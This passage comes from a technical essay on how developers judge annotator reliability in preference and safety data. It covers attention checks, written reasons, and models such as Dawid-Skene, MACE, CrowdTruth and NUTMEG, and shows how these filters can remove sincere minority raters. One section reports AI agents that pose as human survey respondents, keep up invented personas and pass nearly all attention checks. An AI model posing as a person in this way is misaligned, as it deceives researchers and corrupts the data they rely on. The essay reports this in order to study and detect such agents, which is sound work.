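Some labels come from ordinary users, whom a chatbot occasionally asks to choose between two answers to their own question. Developers can't insert a question with a known answer here, because users write the prompts. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose taking the two answers from models of different strength. If μ is the share of comparisons that the stronger model wins in the population, and η is a user's attentiveness from 0 to 1, then

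P(user chooses the stronger model) = 1/2 + η(μ − 1/2).

When μ is 0.74, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model's answer 74% of the time, while a random clicker picks it 50% of the time. With 50 labels per user, the standard error is about seven points, so the two are usually distinguishable. Cai and Li simulated 400 such users, using a reward model to simulate attentive choices. They kept the 80% of users who seemed most attentive and trained a language model on those users' labels. Its win rate against the untrained model was 64%, compared with 60% when they kept everyone. Filtering made no difference when both answers came from the same model, so that μ was 0.5.

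The simulation contained no users with minority tastes. In the formula, every attentive user shares the population's preferences, so the method tests for agreement with the majority. Someone who likes the weaker model's answers half the time gets an attentiveness of zero.

Some users who look careless probably just hold different views. Altinisik, Mubarek and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Cultural Knowledge*, asked native Arabic speakers to rate the cultural appropriateness of six models' answers from 1 to 5. On questions about vice and prohibited conduct, GPT-5 averaged 2.49, while Fanar 2.0, a model built for Arabic speakers, averaged 3.77. If a chatbot company treated GPT-5 as the stronger of the two, a user who shared these raters' views would look careless for preferring Fanar's answers on the questions where those views mattered most.

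### Written reasons

Altinisik and colleagues also required a written reason for every rating, which gives much better evidence than a click. They examined the 50 answers on which the three raters disagreed most. All 50 had received both a 1 and a 5, which is almost inevitable when selecting the widest disagreements, but in nearly every case the raters who gave those scores had both written a coherent reason.

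A user asked for a Facebook post about the harms of the hijab, and the model refused. Two raters gave the refusal a 5 because it respected Islamic values, and the third gave it a 1 for failing to do the task. Another prompt asked for a story about a woman who divides an inheritance equally with her infant brother. One rater gave all six models' stories a 5 because nothing in them conflicted with religion or culture. Two others gave a 1 because the stories praised a division that contradicts Islamic inheritance law. A test for identical answers would have flagged the rater who gave every story a 5, even though that rater was applying a consistent principle about fiction.

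Altinisik and colleagues treated a rating as an error when the reason given for it didn't support it. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues had developed a more demanding procedure in *VariErr NLI* (2024). Four annotators judged whether one sentence followed from another in 500 examples and gave a reason for each label. In a second round, they judged whether all the labels and reasons, including their own, made sense. A label counted as an error if the annotators who had given it no longer accepted their reasons, and as legitimate variation if they still accepted them, even if the others rejected it.

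The second round protects sincere minorities, because nobody else can overrule an annotator's considered view. But it doubles much of the work, and a stubborn annotator can stand by a mistake. Requiring reasons of a minimum length would have shifted the pool in Altinisik and colleagues' data towards strict judgements, because the strictest raters wrote longer reasons with more evidence. It would also put people at a disadvantage if they write in a second language or can't easily put their strong moral intuitions into words.

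### Answers written by AI

A coherent reason no longer shows that a person wrote it. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention-check trials. The agent kept its answers consistent with an invented persona and matched its writing to the persona's education level. An agent like this would pass most of the tests above, including many tests of consistency.

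It is less clear how many respondents use such agents. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tried 12 tests on people who took a survey in person and on several AI agents, and kept the five that best separated the two groups. An ordinary attention check was one of the seven they dropped. The share of respondents who failed at least one of the five ranged from 6% on the survey platform Prolific to 41% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, compared with 2.4% of those tested in person. Some of these failures may have come from people who looked up or pasted answers.

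Research funded by Prolific gives lower figures. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the study flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but around 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. Westwood objected that Prolific has a financial interest in the result and hasn't let outsiders examine its detection tool. Both studies still found much worse data on Mechanical Turk than on Prolific, so the choice of platform seems to matter a great deal.

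*Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent completing one survey is a much smaller threat than agents that keep up false identities on a platform for months. One author works for Prolific and another used to advise it. The paper treats people who use a chatbot to help with their answers as a separate problem, which may be more common. Westwood cites a 2024 survey in which 34.3% of respondents on Prolific said they had used AI for written answers. In a pilot described in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question. Some may have done so innocently, but the figure is high enough to make written explanations doubtful evidence of effort.

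These studies are about surveys, and annotation work may attract more sophisticated cheating because it can pay more. In Zhang and colleagues' study, only one agent evaded every test it faced, and its designer knew the tests in advance. The agent cost $6.23 per survey to run, while participants earned $1. High enough pay or cheap enough models would make such an agent profitable. Developers probably need to verify annotators' identities and have some of them work in person.

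### Combining the signs

No single sign of non-engagement is reliable enough, but a developer can combine several that don't depend on the annotator's opinions. Three seem suitable: choosing the same side of the screen even though the responses are shuffled, failing factual checks, and answering too quickly to have read the text at the annotator's usual pace. A reasonable rule is to discard a block of labels only if it shows at least two of these signs. The rule should ignore how often the annotator agrees with other people and whether they always favour the same kind of response.

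One rule is to flag only annotators who show at least two of three signs, which are failed attention checks, very fast responses and suspicious answer patterns. If each sign wrongly flagged 10% of attentive annotators, and the errors were independent, the rule would flag only 2.8% of them. If each sign caught 80% of careless annotators, the rule would catch about 90%. The actual figures would be worse because real errors overlap, since someone who skims will both finish early and miss checks. The rule is also weak against deliberate fraud. Only about 5% of Pew's bogus respondents both failed the attention check and finished too fast.

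A time limit may well flag the annotator who quickly rejects every response that endorses ending a life. But the responses she rejects appear on the left about half the time, so her clicks don't favour one side. She should also pass factual checks on other subjects, as long as the developer doesn't hide them deep in a response she has already rejected. Only her speed counts against her, so she stays in the pool.

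If the form asks for reasons, an annotator may write the same sentence every time. The developer shouldn't count that against her, because the sentence explains each choice equally well. If the sentence didn't fit a prompt, such as one about a sick horse, the developer could discard that label and keep the rest.

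## Reliability scores based on agreement, and whom they remove

Many datasets lack attention checks, response times and written reasons, so a developer may have only the labels to judge annotators by. The usual approach is to score each annotator by how well her labels agree with other people's. These methods come from tasks with one right answer, where someone who often disagrees with everyone else is probably making mistakes. Fleisig and colleagues note that filtering annotators by their labels is still common, and they tested what happens when people can legitimately disagree.

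### Error rates without an answer key

The oldest method comes from medicine, where several doctors may take a history from the same patient and record different answers. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate each doctor's error rates even when nobody knows the true answer.

Their model assumes that every item has one true category. Each annotator has a confusion matrix, a table giving the probability of each answer for each true category. If we knew the true categories, we could count each annotator's errors, and if we knew the error rates, we could work out the probable true categories. The expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm starts from a guess at the true categories, such as the majority vote, and alternates between these two calculations until the estimates barely change.

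The model's estimate can contradict the majority. In an example from *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014), two annotators choose category 1 and a third chooses category 2. The model gives category 1 a probability of only 11%, because category 2 is four times as common and the third annotator is more accurate than the others. An annotator who picks category 1 nine times in ten, regardless of the item, has no effect on the estimate, which is how a developer would want to treat a spammer.

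An annotator who consistently disagrees with the majority fares worse than a spammer, whose answers the model merely ignores. Someone who is always wrong is as informative as someone who is always right, because the model can reverse her answers. Suppose two communities take opposite sides on every question in a dataset about assisted dying. The model will treat the larger community's answers as the truth and count every vote for response A from the smaller community as evidence for response B.

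Skene soon helped apply the approach to medical judgements that leave more room for opinion. Wilson, Williams and colleagues (1980), in *Assessment of fitness for surgical procedures and the variability of anaesthetists' judgments*, asked ten anaesthetists to judge whether 200 patients were fit for an operation. They found clusters of anaesthetists who agreed well with each other, and they also estimated a single "true" fitness category for each patient. If the clusters reflected different professional standards, using a single category would have treated at least one of those standards as error.

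Researchers still use the Dawid-Skene model, including for labels produced by language models. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026), on combining AI judges' verdicts, treats it as the starting point of the field. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used it to merge the labels of two AI classifiers, with 400 human labels to initialize the estimates. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends it when agreement between models is low. On a contested moral question, though, low agreement may mean that there is no single answer to recover.

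### How MACE decides who was spamming

MACE replaces the confusion matrix with a simpler description of each annotator. Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, give each one a reliability θ, the probability that she isn't spamming on a given item, and a personal distribution ξ from which she draws labels when she is. The model assumes that labels arise in four steps:

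1. For each item, draw a true label, with all labels equally likely.
2. For each annotator, draw whether she is spamming on this item. The probability that she is spamming is 1 − θ.
3. If she isn't spamming, she copies the true label.
4. If she is spamming, she draws a label from ξ, which is the same for every item.

Fitting the model means inferring the true labels, the reliabilities and the spamming habits from the recorded labels. Hovy and colleagues acknowledge that real annotators don't always get the right answer when they try, but they assumed that they always do to keep the model simple enough to fit without any known answers.

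Suppose five annotators judge whether a chatbot's answer about assisted dying is safe. Three say "unsafe" and two say "safe". Each has a reliability of 0.8 and guesses uniformly when spamming. An annotator then gives the true label with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9 and the other label with probability 0.1. The odds that the true label is "unsafe" are

(0.9³ × 0.1²) / (0.1³ × 0.9²) = 9 to 1,

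which is a probability of 0.90.

If the true label is "unsafe", anyone who said "safe" must have been spamming, because the model doesn't allow for honest mistakes or different views. If the true label is "safe", a dissenter may still have been spamming and picked it by luck, with probability 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. The probability that each dissenter was spamming is therefore 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.11, or about 0.91. The same calculation for the three who said "unsafe" gives 0.20. Nothing in the data suggests that the two dissenters made less effort, and they may have been the only ones who read to the end.

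The odds depend only on the difference between the two counts, so a larger pool makes the model more confident even when opinion is almost evenly divided. If 100 such annotators split 52 to 48, the odds are 9⁴, or 6,561 to 1. If ten split five to five, the model gives each answer a 50% chance of being right, but it still gives each annotator a 56% chance of having spammed.

The damage grows as the model re-estimates reliability. Suppose the three who said "unsafe" belong to one community and the two who said "safe" to another. All five agree on 70% of the items and split along community lines on the rest. If we keep the guessing uniform, the best-fitting reliability is 1 for the three and 0.4 for the two, which is the score of someone who spams 60% of the time, even though the two answered every item sincerely.

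MACE works well on the tasks for which Hovy and colleagues designed it. They tested it on three language tasks with expert answers, including one that asked whether one sentence followed from another. The best version's reliability estimates correlated with annotators' accuracy at 0.90 or 0.91. Average Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, correlated with accuracy at 0.13 to 0.80.

### CrowdTruth and average kappa

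CrowdTruth is based on the idea that disagreement can come from the item instead of the annotator. *CrowdTruth 2.0* (Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues, 2018) gives every item a quality score based on how well annotators agree about it, and gives low-scoring items less weight when scoring annotators. An annotator's score is her average agreement with each of the others multiplied by the similarity between her labels and everyone else's combined. Because the item scores also depend on the annotator scores, the calculation starts with every score at 1 and repeats until the scores stop changing.

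In the first round, the two dissenters in the three-to-two vote would each score 0.25 × 0.32 = 0.08 on that item, and the other three would each score 0.50 × 0.71 = 0.35. The item would score 0.4, compared with 1 for a unanimous item, so the difference between the two groups would count for less in the annotators' overall scores.

This protects communities of similar size much better than it protects a small one. *Finding the Ground-Truth from Multiple Labellers* (2021) explains that one dissenter against 19 is penalized heavily because the item looks clear. By the same first-round arithmetic, such an item would score 0.9, while one that split ten to ten would score 0.47. A community that supplies one annotator in 20 would therefore receive nearly the full penalty whenever it disagreed with the rest. Dumitrache and colleagues say that agreement between pairs of annotators can help identify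 "communities of thought", but the final score averages all the pairs, which hides any such group.

Cohen's kappa corrects the agreement between two annotators for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is the rate at which two annotators would match if each kept her usual mix of labels but assigned them at random. A developer scores each annotator by averaging her kappas with each of the other annotators, then removes the people with the lowest averages.

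Passonneau and Carpenter point out that accurate annotators can have low kappas when one label is much more common than the others. If 95% of items are safe and two annotators are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, they agree on 82% of items but their kappa is only 0.25. Kappa also treats two annotators who make the same mistake as agreeing. Hovy and colleagues object that removing the people with the lowest agreement always raises the average, however good their work was, so a higher average is no evidence that the right people were removed. There is also no natural stopping point before only one annotator remains.

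### Testing the filters on known spammers

To find out whom these methods remove, Fleisig and colleagues needed datasets in which many people had answered the same questions and whose creators had kept the answers of people they judged to be spammers. They considered 22 datasets and could use only two. The preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, were among those that lacked the necessary information.

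The first was the smaller part of DICES, including the 19 of its 123 raters whom the original researchers had flagged. The second came from Huang, Fleisig and Klein's (2023) survey of Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, in *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP*. Fleisig and colleagues used 16 of the survey's questions, each with a seven-point scale, and counted 40 of the 207 respondents as spammers.

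They ranked everyone by MACE reliability, CrowdTruth score or average kappa, removed the lowest-ranked people one by one, and compared the results with removing people at random. They measured how accurately each method separated spammers from genuine annotators. They also measured the entropy of the remaining labels on each item, which is zero when everyone gives the same label and highest when all labels are equally common. They calculated error as the average gap across items between the mean label of the remaining people and the mean label of all genuine annotators.

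Removing nobody already classifies 85% of the DICES raters and 81% of the survey respondents correctly, so these figures are the baselines for accuracy. Removing a spammer raises accuracy, and removing a genuine annotator lowers it by the same amount. On the survey, no method beat the baseline at any cut-off, so at least half of the people removed at each one were people the original researchers had considered genuine. On DICES, CrowdTruth soon fell below the baseline, while MACE and kappa stayed above it until they had removed about 10% of the raters. Their accuracy was highest when they removed 2% to 4%, which is at most five people and leaves at least 14 of the 19 spammers in the data.

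As the methods removed more people, the remaining labels became less varied. CrowdTruth reduced entropy the most, even though its designers meant it to respect disagreement. Removing random clickers should also lower entropy, so a drop isn't harmful in itself. The error measure is better evidence of harm, and it eventually rose under every method. On DICES it rose fastest under CrowdTruth, and on the survey it changed little until about 5% of the respondents had been removed. Fleisig and colleagues therefore recommend that developers who rely on these scores remove fewer than 5% of annotators.

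The minority of spammers who stood out, mainly in DICES, gave unusually uniform answers. Methods that look for people who disagree with the rest have trouble catching these spammers, because someone who always gives the most popular answer agrees with others fairly often.

Fleisig and colleagues checked this explanation by replacing the real spammers with simulated ones.

| Simulated spammers | DICES | Mechanical Turk survey |
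|---|---|---|
| Always give the most common answer | MACE identified all of them; CrowdTruth and kappa never beat removing nobody | No method beat removing nobody |
| Answer at random | All three methods beat removing nobody; kappa did best | All three methods beat removing nobody |

MACE did well with uniform spammers in DICES because it can learn that a person spams by repeating one label. It failed on the survey because the most common answer was the same for most questions. The simulated spammers always gave that answer, so they seemed to be right and looked more competent than genuine respondents.

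The explanation fits CrowdTruth better than it fits kappa. An annotator who always gives the same label has a kappa of zero with anyone whose answers vary, because her agreement is no better than chance. If two annotators both always give that label, their kappa is undefined, because it is zero divided by zero. The poor result for kappa may therefore depend partly on how the software scored pairs of simulated spammers.

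The real "known spammers" are also less certain than the name suggests. In DICES, giving every conversation the same label was one of the reasons for flagging a rater, so the finding that identifiable spammers are uniform partly follows from how they were identified. The survey avoids this because Huang, Fleisig and Klein looked for spam in the written answers, not the ratings. They report dropping 59 responses for spam or incompleteness, of which 19 were presumably incomplete. But the uniform group is much less visible there. It seems safer to conclude that the filters remove many genuine people than that real spammers are usually uniform.

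The manual check in DICES also removed a larger share of some groups than of others. Aroyo and colleagues give the make-up of the pool before and after the check, which implies that they removed 14 of the 61 men, five of the 62 women and none of the 22 Latine raters. The men may have been more careless, or the criteria may have suited some styles of rating better than others. Nobody has reported whom MACE, CrowdTruth or kappa would have removed from each group.

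Scoring people by agreement may also change how they answer. Huang, Fleisig and Klein found that workers care a great deal about their approval rates, because a drop can shut them out of future tasks. An annotator who expects a client to reject unusual answers has good reason to answer as she thinks the majority will. If she does, her real view is missing from the data before anyone filters it.

### The same assumption in preference learning

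Some recent work on training language models still assumes one right answer. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, July 2026) applies the Dawid-Skene model to preference labels. The method assumes that every comparison has a hidden true preference: response A, response B or a tie. The researchers say they mean only to combine conflicting labels into a coherent signal, not to impose one objectively correct answer. In practice, the method still picks a winner or drops the pair.

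Each annotator gets a three-by-three confusion matrix. Her reliability is the average of its diagonal entries, which are the probabilities that her label matches each possible inferred preference. An annotator whose labels are unrelated to the inferred preference scores one third, whether she clicks at random or always chooses the same side. The average score in MultiPref was 0.646. The researchers found that most annotators scoring below 0.4 had labelled too few items for a stable estimate, so a cut-off at 0.4 would mainly remove people who had done little work.

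Huang, Zong and colleagues say that people who label many ambiguous pairs aren't penalized for it. At best this is partly true, because the Dawid-Skene model has no term for how hard an item is.

The method then trains the language model with a version of direct preference optimization that gives contested pairs less weight. If p is the reliability-weighted share of votes for A, leaving out ties, the agreement score is

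s = 1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

and the pair's weight is (tanh(s/λ) + 1)/2, where λ controls how sharply the weight rises with agreement. With λ at 1, a unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88. A pair on which five equally reliable annotators split three to two gets 0.51, so it still has more than half the influence of a unanimous one.

Dropping pairs is the harsher step. Combining the labels without weights produced ties on 12% of the MultiPref comparisons. The new method inferred ties on 29% and removed them all. In HelpSteer2, the share of ties rose from 12% to 32%. Huang, Zong and colleagues describe the extra ties as ambiguous, noisy samples that would confuse the model. But *Diverging Preferences* examined samples of the disagreements in these two datasets and attributed most of them to differences in what people wanted.

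The method improved most benchmark results. For a small Llama model trained on MultiPref, it raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 35.6% to 38.3% and the win rate on Arena-Hard from 43.7% to 46.6%, though a Qwen model trained the same way lost about a point on Arena-Hard. Each benchmark reports only an overall win rate, so we can't tell from these results whether the trained model became worse for a community whose preferences the method had dropped.

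It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from knowing who is reliable. HelpSteer2 has no annotator identities, so Huang, Zong and colleagues used each label's position in the list as a stand-in. "Annotator 3" may therefore be many different people, yet the method still helped. Huang, Zong and colleagues take this as a sign that the positions capture real differences in how people label. Alternatively, discarding contested pairs may raise the scores regardless of who gave the labels. The researchers did try removing the pairs on which annotators felt least confident, which helped less than the full method. But people can be confident and still disagree, so a better control would remove the same number of pairs, choosing those with the most closely split votes.

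### When one right answer is a fair assumption

These models can still be useful where a right answer exists. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) compared ways of combining votes on whether a product belongs in a category such as fresh apples. With three to seven simulated annotators per item, the Dawid-Skene model was six to seven percentage points more accurate than majority voting. The advantage was still 3.0 to 3.5 points when none of the annotators were deliberately wrong.

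Some preference comparisons have a right answer. One response may name the wrong president of South Africa, contradict itself or just repeat the prompt. If annotators understand that they are judging accuracy or basic competence, someone who often prefers the flawed response is probably careless or confused. Even then, a reliability score based on agreement works only if most annotators are right more often than not and their errors are largely independent. A widespread misconception breaks both conditions and makes the best-informed annotator look the least reliable.

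Safety judgements don't clearly qualify. In the smaller part of DICES, the majority of raters disagreed with a safety expert on 34% of the conversations. In most of these cases (30% of all conversations), the expert considered the conversation unsafe and the majority considered it safe. A model that infers the truth from agreement would tend to label these conversations safe, and would give lower reliability scores to the raters who agreed with the expert.

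A developer could instead estimate reliability only from pairs with a checkable answer, so that an annotator's moral opinions don't affect her score. A low score would be a reason to look more closely at her work, but not to discard her moral judgements automatically, since she may know little about the facts in question or be reading in a second language. For contested pairs, *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) replaces MACE's single true label with a separate one for each community.

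## Estimating each community's view and each annotator's reliability together

A model that allows only one true label per item must treat annotators who consistently disagree with the majority as careless. Ivey and colleagues designed NUTMEG to lower an annotator's estimated reliability only when she disagrees with other members of her own community.

### How NUTMEG works

Like MACE, NUTMEG gives each annotator a reliability θ and a personal guessing pattern, but the developer must also specify each annotator's community in advance. For each item, the model draws one true label per community instead of one overall, again with all labels equally likely. An annotator gives her community's true label unless she is spamming, in which case she draws a label from her guessing pattern, as in MACE. Ivey and colleagues start by expecting most annotators to be either very reliable or very unreliable.

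In the earlier three-to-two vote on whether an answer about assisted dying was safe, each annotator had a reliability of 0.8 and guessed uniformly, and MACE's assumptions made it about 91% likely that each dissenter was spamming. If the two dissenters form a community of their own, the odds that its true label is "safe" are

0.9² / 0.1² = 81 to 1,

which is a probability of 0.988. In that case, each of them may still have been spamming and picked "safe" by luck, with probability 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. If the true label is "unsafe", both must have been spamming. The probability that each was spamming is therefore 0.988 × 0.11 + 0.012 × 1, or about 0.12. The figure for the other three falls too, from 0.20 to 0.11, because the dissenters' votes no longer count against them.

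The same thing happens over many items. When the two groups agreed on 70% of items and split along community lines on the rest, the best-fitting reliability for the smaller group was 0.4 under MACE, whereas under NUTMEG it was 1 for every annotator.

Nothing in the model connects one community's labels to another's, so fitting NUTMEG amounts to running MACE separately on each community. A community therefore needs at least three members before the model can work out each one's reliability. If an annotator is the only member, there is nobody to compare her with, and the probability that she was spamming stays at 0.2 whatever she answers. Two members who guess uniformly when they spam agree at a rate of (1 + θ₁θ₂)/2, which is enough to estimate the product of their reliabilities but not to tell which of them is careless.

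The assumption that all true labels are equally likely also causes errors when a community sincerely gives every item the same label. Suppose a community judges all 100 conversations in a dataset unsafe. If true labels are like coin flips, 100 identical ones are extraordinarily unlikely, whereas a spammer who always clicks "unsafe" would produce them every time. The model would therefore classify the entire community as spammers. A developer can avoid this by including plenty of conversations that the community should consider safe.

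When nobody from a community has labelled an item, NUTMEG can estimate that community's view by finding items that the other communities answered the same way as this one and averaging the missing community's views on those. This attributes to the community an opinion on the item that none of its members expressed. Ivey and colleagues turned the feature off when they trained classifiers on real data, to avoid adding noise.

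### Simulated communities and real ones

Ivey and colleagues first tested NUTMEG on simulated labels to compare its estimates with the truth. They created 150 annotators, 80% in a majority and 20% in a minority, and 500 items with two possible labels. The two communities held opposite views on some share of the items, which the researchers varied from none to all. Each annotator spammed at their own rate, with an average of up to 25%, and otherwise gave their community's view. Each item received five labels, so each annotator labeled about 17 items.

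MACE, majority voting and three other methods that assume a single truth recovered the majority's views well, but they made more errors on the minority's views as the two communities disagreed on more items. NUTMEG recovered both, though it was less accurate for the minority. Its reliability estimates had an average correlation of 0.81 with the annotators' true reliability, compared with 0.58 for MACE. Neither correlation differed significantly between the two communities, but MACE may still have treated them unequally, because a correlation within a group stays the same if a method lowers every member's estimate by the same amount.

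NUTMEG overestimated how often the communities disagreed when they rarely did, and underestimated it when they nearly always did. We would expect this if it estimates each community's labels separately. For example, if it gets the minority's label wrong on 10% of items and always gets the majority's right, it will estimate 10% disagreement when the communities never disagree and 90% when they always do. A small estimated difference between two communities is therefore weak evidence that they differ at all.

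A further simulation varied the minority's size and the number of labels per item, with 10% spam and the majority and minority holding opposite views on 20% of items. NUTMEG recovered the minority's views with 92% accuracy from five labels per item when the minority made up 30% of the pool, but it needed more than 15 labels per item to do as well when the minority made up 10%. Copying the majority's answers would already give 80% accuracy, because the two groups agreed on the other 80% of items.

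Five labels from a pool with a 30% minority include 1.5 from the minority on average, and so do 15 labels from a pool with a 10% minority. How well a community's view can be estimated depends on how many of its members see each item. Deliberately assigning annotators from each community costs much less than collecting more labels at random. If three people from each of two communities judge every item, and each spams 10% of the time, a majority vote within each community is right about 99% of the time with six labels per item.

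These simulations show that NUTMEG works when its assumptions are true. The simulated annotators followed the same rules as the model, which received each annotator's community as input.

Ivey and colleagues tested NUTMEG on real annotators using POPQUORN, a dataset of offensiveness and politeness ratings that records the annotators' gender, age, race and education. They ran NUTMEG separately for each of these traits, trained a classifier on the resulting labels, and checked how closely its predictions matched the mix of labels from each group in a new set of annotators. The classifier did better on politeness than classifiers trained on majority votes, on MACE's labels or on every individual label, but the differences on offensiveness were not significant.

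Ivey and colleagues interpret the second result as a case where views don't vary systematically between demographic groups. When they read the examples, they saw a different kind of disagreement. Some annotators found an encouraging remark offensive because it contained vulgar language, while others excused an unkind one because they read it as sarcasm. NUTMEG would treat such differences within a group as spam.

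### A version for choices between two responses

A developer training a reward model needs scores for responses, which NUTMEG doesn't provide. Liu and colleagues describe a common extension of the Bradley-Terry formula that multiplies the difference between two scores by the annotator's reliability. Giving each community its own scores as well produces a pairwise counterpart to NUTMEG:

P(annotator j prefers y1 to y2) = sigmoid(b_j × (r_g(y1) − r_g(y2))),

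where b_j is the annotator's reliability and r_g(y) is the score that her community g gives to response y. If her community scores y1 two points higher, she chooses it 88% of the time when b_j is 1, 73% of the time when it is 0.5, and half the time when it is 0.

This multiplier doesn't describe non-engagement very well. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) models an uncommitted annotator in two ways. In one, a multiplier weakens her preference on every item. In the other, she judges some items properly and picks at random on the rest. The table shows how often she would choose the response her community favours, with a multiplier of 0.5 or with random choices on half the items.

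| Lead in points | Multiplier of 0.5 | Random on half the items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 62% |
| 2 | 73% | 69% |
| 6 | 95% | 75% |

Genuine disagreement and non-engagement look the same on close calls, but an annotator who labels half the items without reading them will also get some obvious ones wrong. To detect this, a developer needs pairs with a clear winner and a model that allows for labels given without reading.

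Even with many votes, the developer can separate b_j from r_g only if they know who gave each label and can assign that person to a community. The comparisons also have to overlap, because whether the data determine the scores depends on which items people compared, as *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) explains.

Even then, the choices depend only on the product of reliability and score difference. If y1 leads by two points in a community whose members have a reliability of 1, they choose it 88% of the time. They would choose it just as often if it led by four points and their reliability were 0.5. The developer can fix the average reliability in each community at 1, which allows comparisons between members of the same community but not between communities, so it remains unclear whether one community cares less about assisted dying or answers less carefully. Factual checks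 could help, as long as both communities want the correct answer equally and take as much care over facts as over moral questions.

The sign of b_j is a more serious problem. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes models with a single set of scores in which an annotator's multiplier can be negative, meaning that she systematically reverses the better and worse options. If two communities have exactly opposite scores, the formula gives the same probabilities whether the second community has opposite values or has the same values and a reliability of −1. A developer therefore can't tell a sincere moral minority from a group of saboteurs by their choices alone. Reversing the labels to "correct" the supposed sabotage would turn the minority's votes into support for the majority.

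Some of the models Liu and colleagues review let reliability vary with the kind of prompt, which is sensible because an annotator can be careful with medical prompts but not with poetry. Others let it depend on the annotator's demographic background. Unless such a model has separate scores for each community, it would record a group's different outlook as lower reliability.

Many annotators also give too few labels for a stable estimate. *PEBS* (2026) uses partial pooling, a standard remedy that pulls each annotator's estimated parameters towards a common average. This seems reasonable for reliability, but pulling a small community's scores towards the average of the whole pool would tend to erase the differences the developer wants to keep.

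If the developer doesn't know the communities, the model has to infer them as well. Pairwise choices can be enough for this if the data record who gave each label. For example, if two equal camps take opposite sides on 20 items, every item splits evenly, but any two annotators agree on either all 20 items or none, so the camps are obvious. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that pairwise choices cannot identify hidden types of annotator and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary, which is too pessimistic for data of this kind.

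Without annotator identities, the combined votes of two types of user determine both sets of scores only for some values of those scores. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) examines when this holds outside a negligible set of exceptions. The exceptions matter because they include the familiar case of two equally large communities with exactly opposite preferences.

### Do the members of a group agree?

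NUTMEG assumes that every engaged member of a community would give the same answer, though Ivey and colleagues acknowledge that real groups vary more than this. The model therefore treats disagreement within a community, but not between communities, as evidence of spamming. If two members of a religious community call an answer unsafe and a third calls it safe, the model's probability that the third was spamming is about 0.91, the same as for the dissenters under MACE.

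If such a person sides with her community half the time, the pairwise formula gives her a reliability of zero. Repeated items would show whether she is clicking at random or has firm views of her own.

How much damage the assumption does depends on how far the members of real groups agree. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, measured agreement within a group using Krippendorff's alpha:

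alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

They measured agreement the same way for pairs with one rater inside the group and one outside. The Group Association Index is agreement within the group divided by agreement with outsiders, so it is above 1 if members agree more with each other than with everyone else. To check whether a result could be due to chance, they shuffled the raters' demographic profiles many times and recalculated the index each time.

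They applied the index to the 104 raters left in the smaller part of DICES and to about 4,300 people in 21 countries who had judged whether social media posts were offensive. The last row of the table comes from the international dataset, in which "Sinosphere" is a region.

| Group | Agreement within the group | Agreement with outsiders | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
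| Latine women | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
| White women | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Asian women | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |
| Over-50s in the Sinosphere | 0.137 | 0.061 | 2.23 |

No group's members came close to all giving the same answer. Latine women agreed with each other more than any other group in DICES did, but they still disagreed 76% as often as chance would predict. The over-50s in the Sinosphere have a very high index mainly because they agreed so little with outsiders. Prabhakaran and colleagues caution that alpha may overcorrect when one label is much more common than the others, and their other measures showed more agreement.

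Demographic categories were also poor guides to where raters disagreed. In DICES, neither age nor gender mattered on its own, and Latine raters were the only racial group with a significant index. White women agreed more with raters outside their group than with one another, and so did Asian women. Prabhakaran and colleagues take this as a sign that these groups contain subgroups that agree with raters elsewhere. Giving Asian women a single true label would therefore misrepresent many of them. There were only nine White men, and their cohesion came largely from a shared tendency to call conversations safe.

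Differences in carelessness can also show up in the index as differences in outlook. Suppose everyone has the same views, but 5% of one group and 25% of the rest click at random. A random clicker agrees with other people only by chance, so agreement above chance shrinks in proportion to the share of careful people on each side of the comparison. The first group's index would be 0.95/0.75, or about 1.27, which is almost the same as the figure for White men. A fairer test divides agreement between the two groups by the square root of the product of their internal agreements. In this example the result is 1, which correctly shows no difference in views. Prabhakaran and colleagues say that more work is needed to separate disagreement worth keeping from problems such as poor training.

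People who shared a political affiliation agreed with one another hardly more than people in the same demographic group did, although political affiliation might seem closer to ethical outlook than age or race. *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues, 2024) applied the same measures to people who had judged whether comments on American news videos were offensive. Alpha was 0.208 among Independents, 0.176 among Democrats and 0.139 among Republicans.

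They then used CrowdTruth to remove low-scoring raters from a dataset of toxic comments. This removed 12 Republicans, three Democrats and two Independents. Agreement among the remaining Republicans rose from 0.185 to 0.307, and their index rose from 0.78 to 1.12. The 12 may have been careless raters whose labels obscured a view that other Republicans shared. Or they may have been sincere Republicans who disagreed with the rest, in which case agreement rose because the filter removed dissent. We can't tell which from the scores, because CrowdTruth gives higher scores to raters who agree with others.

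### Grouping annotators by how they answer

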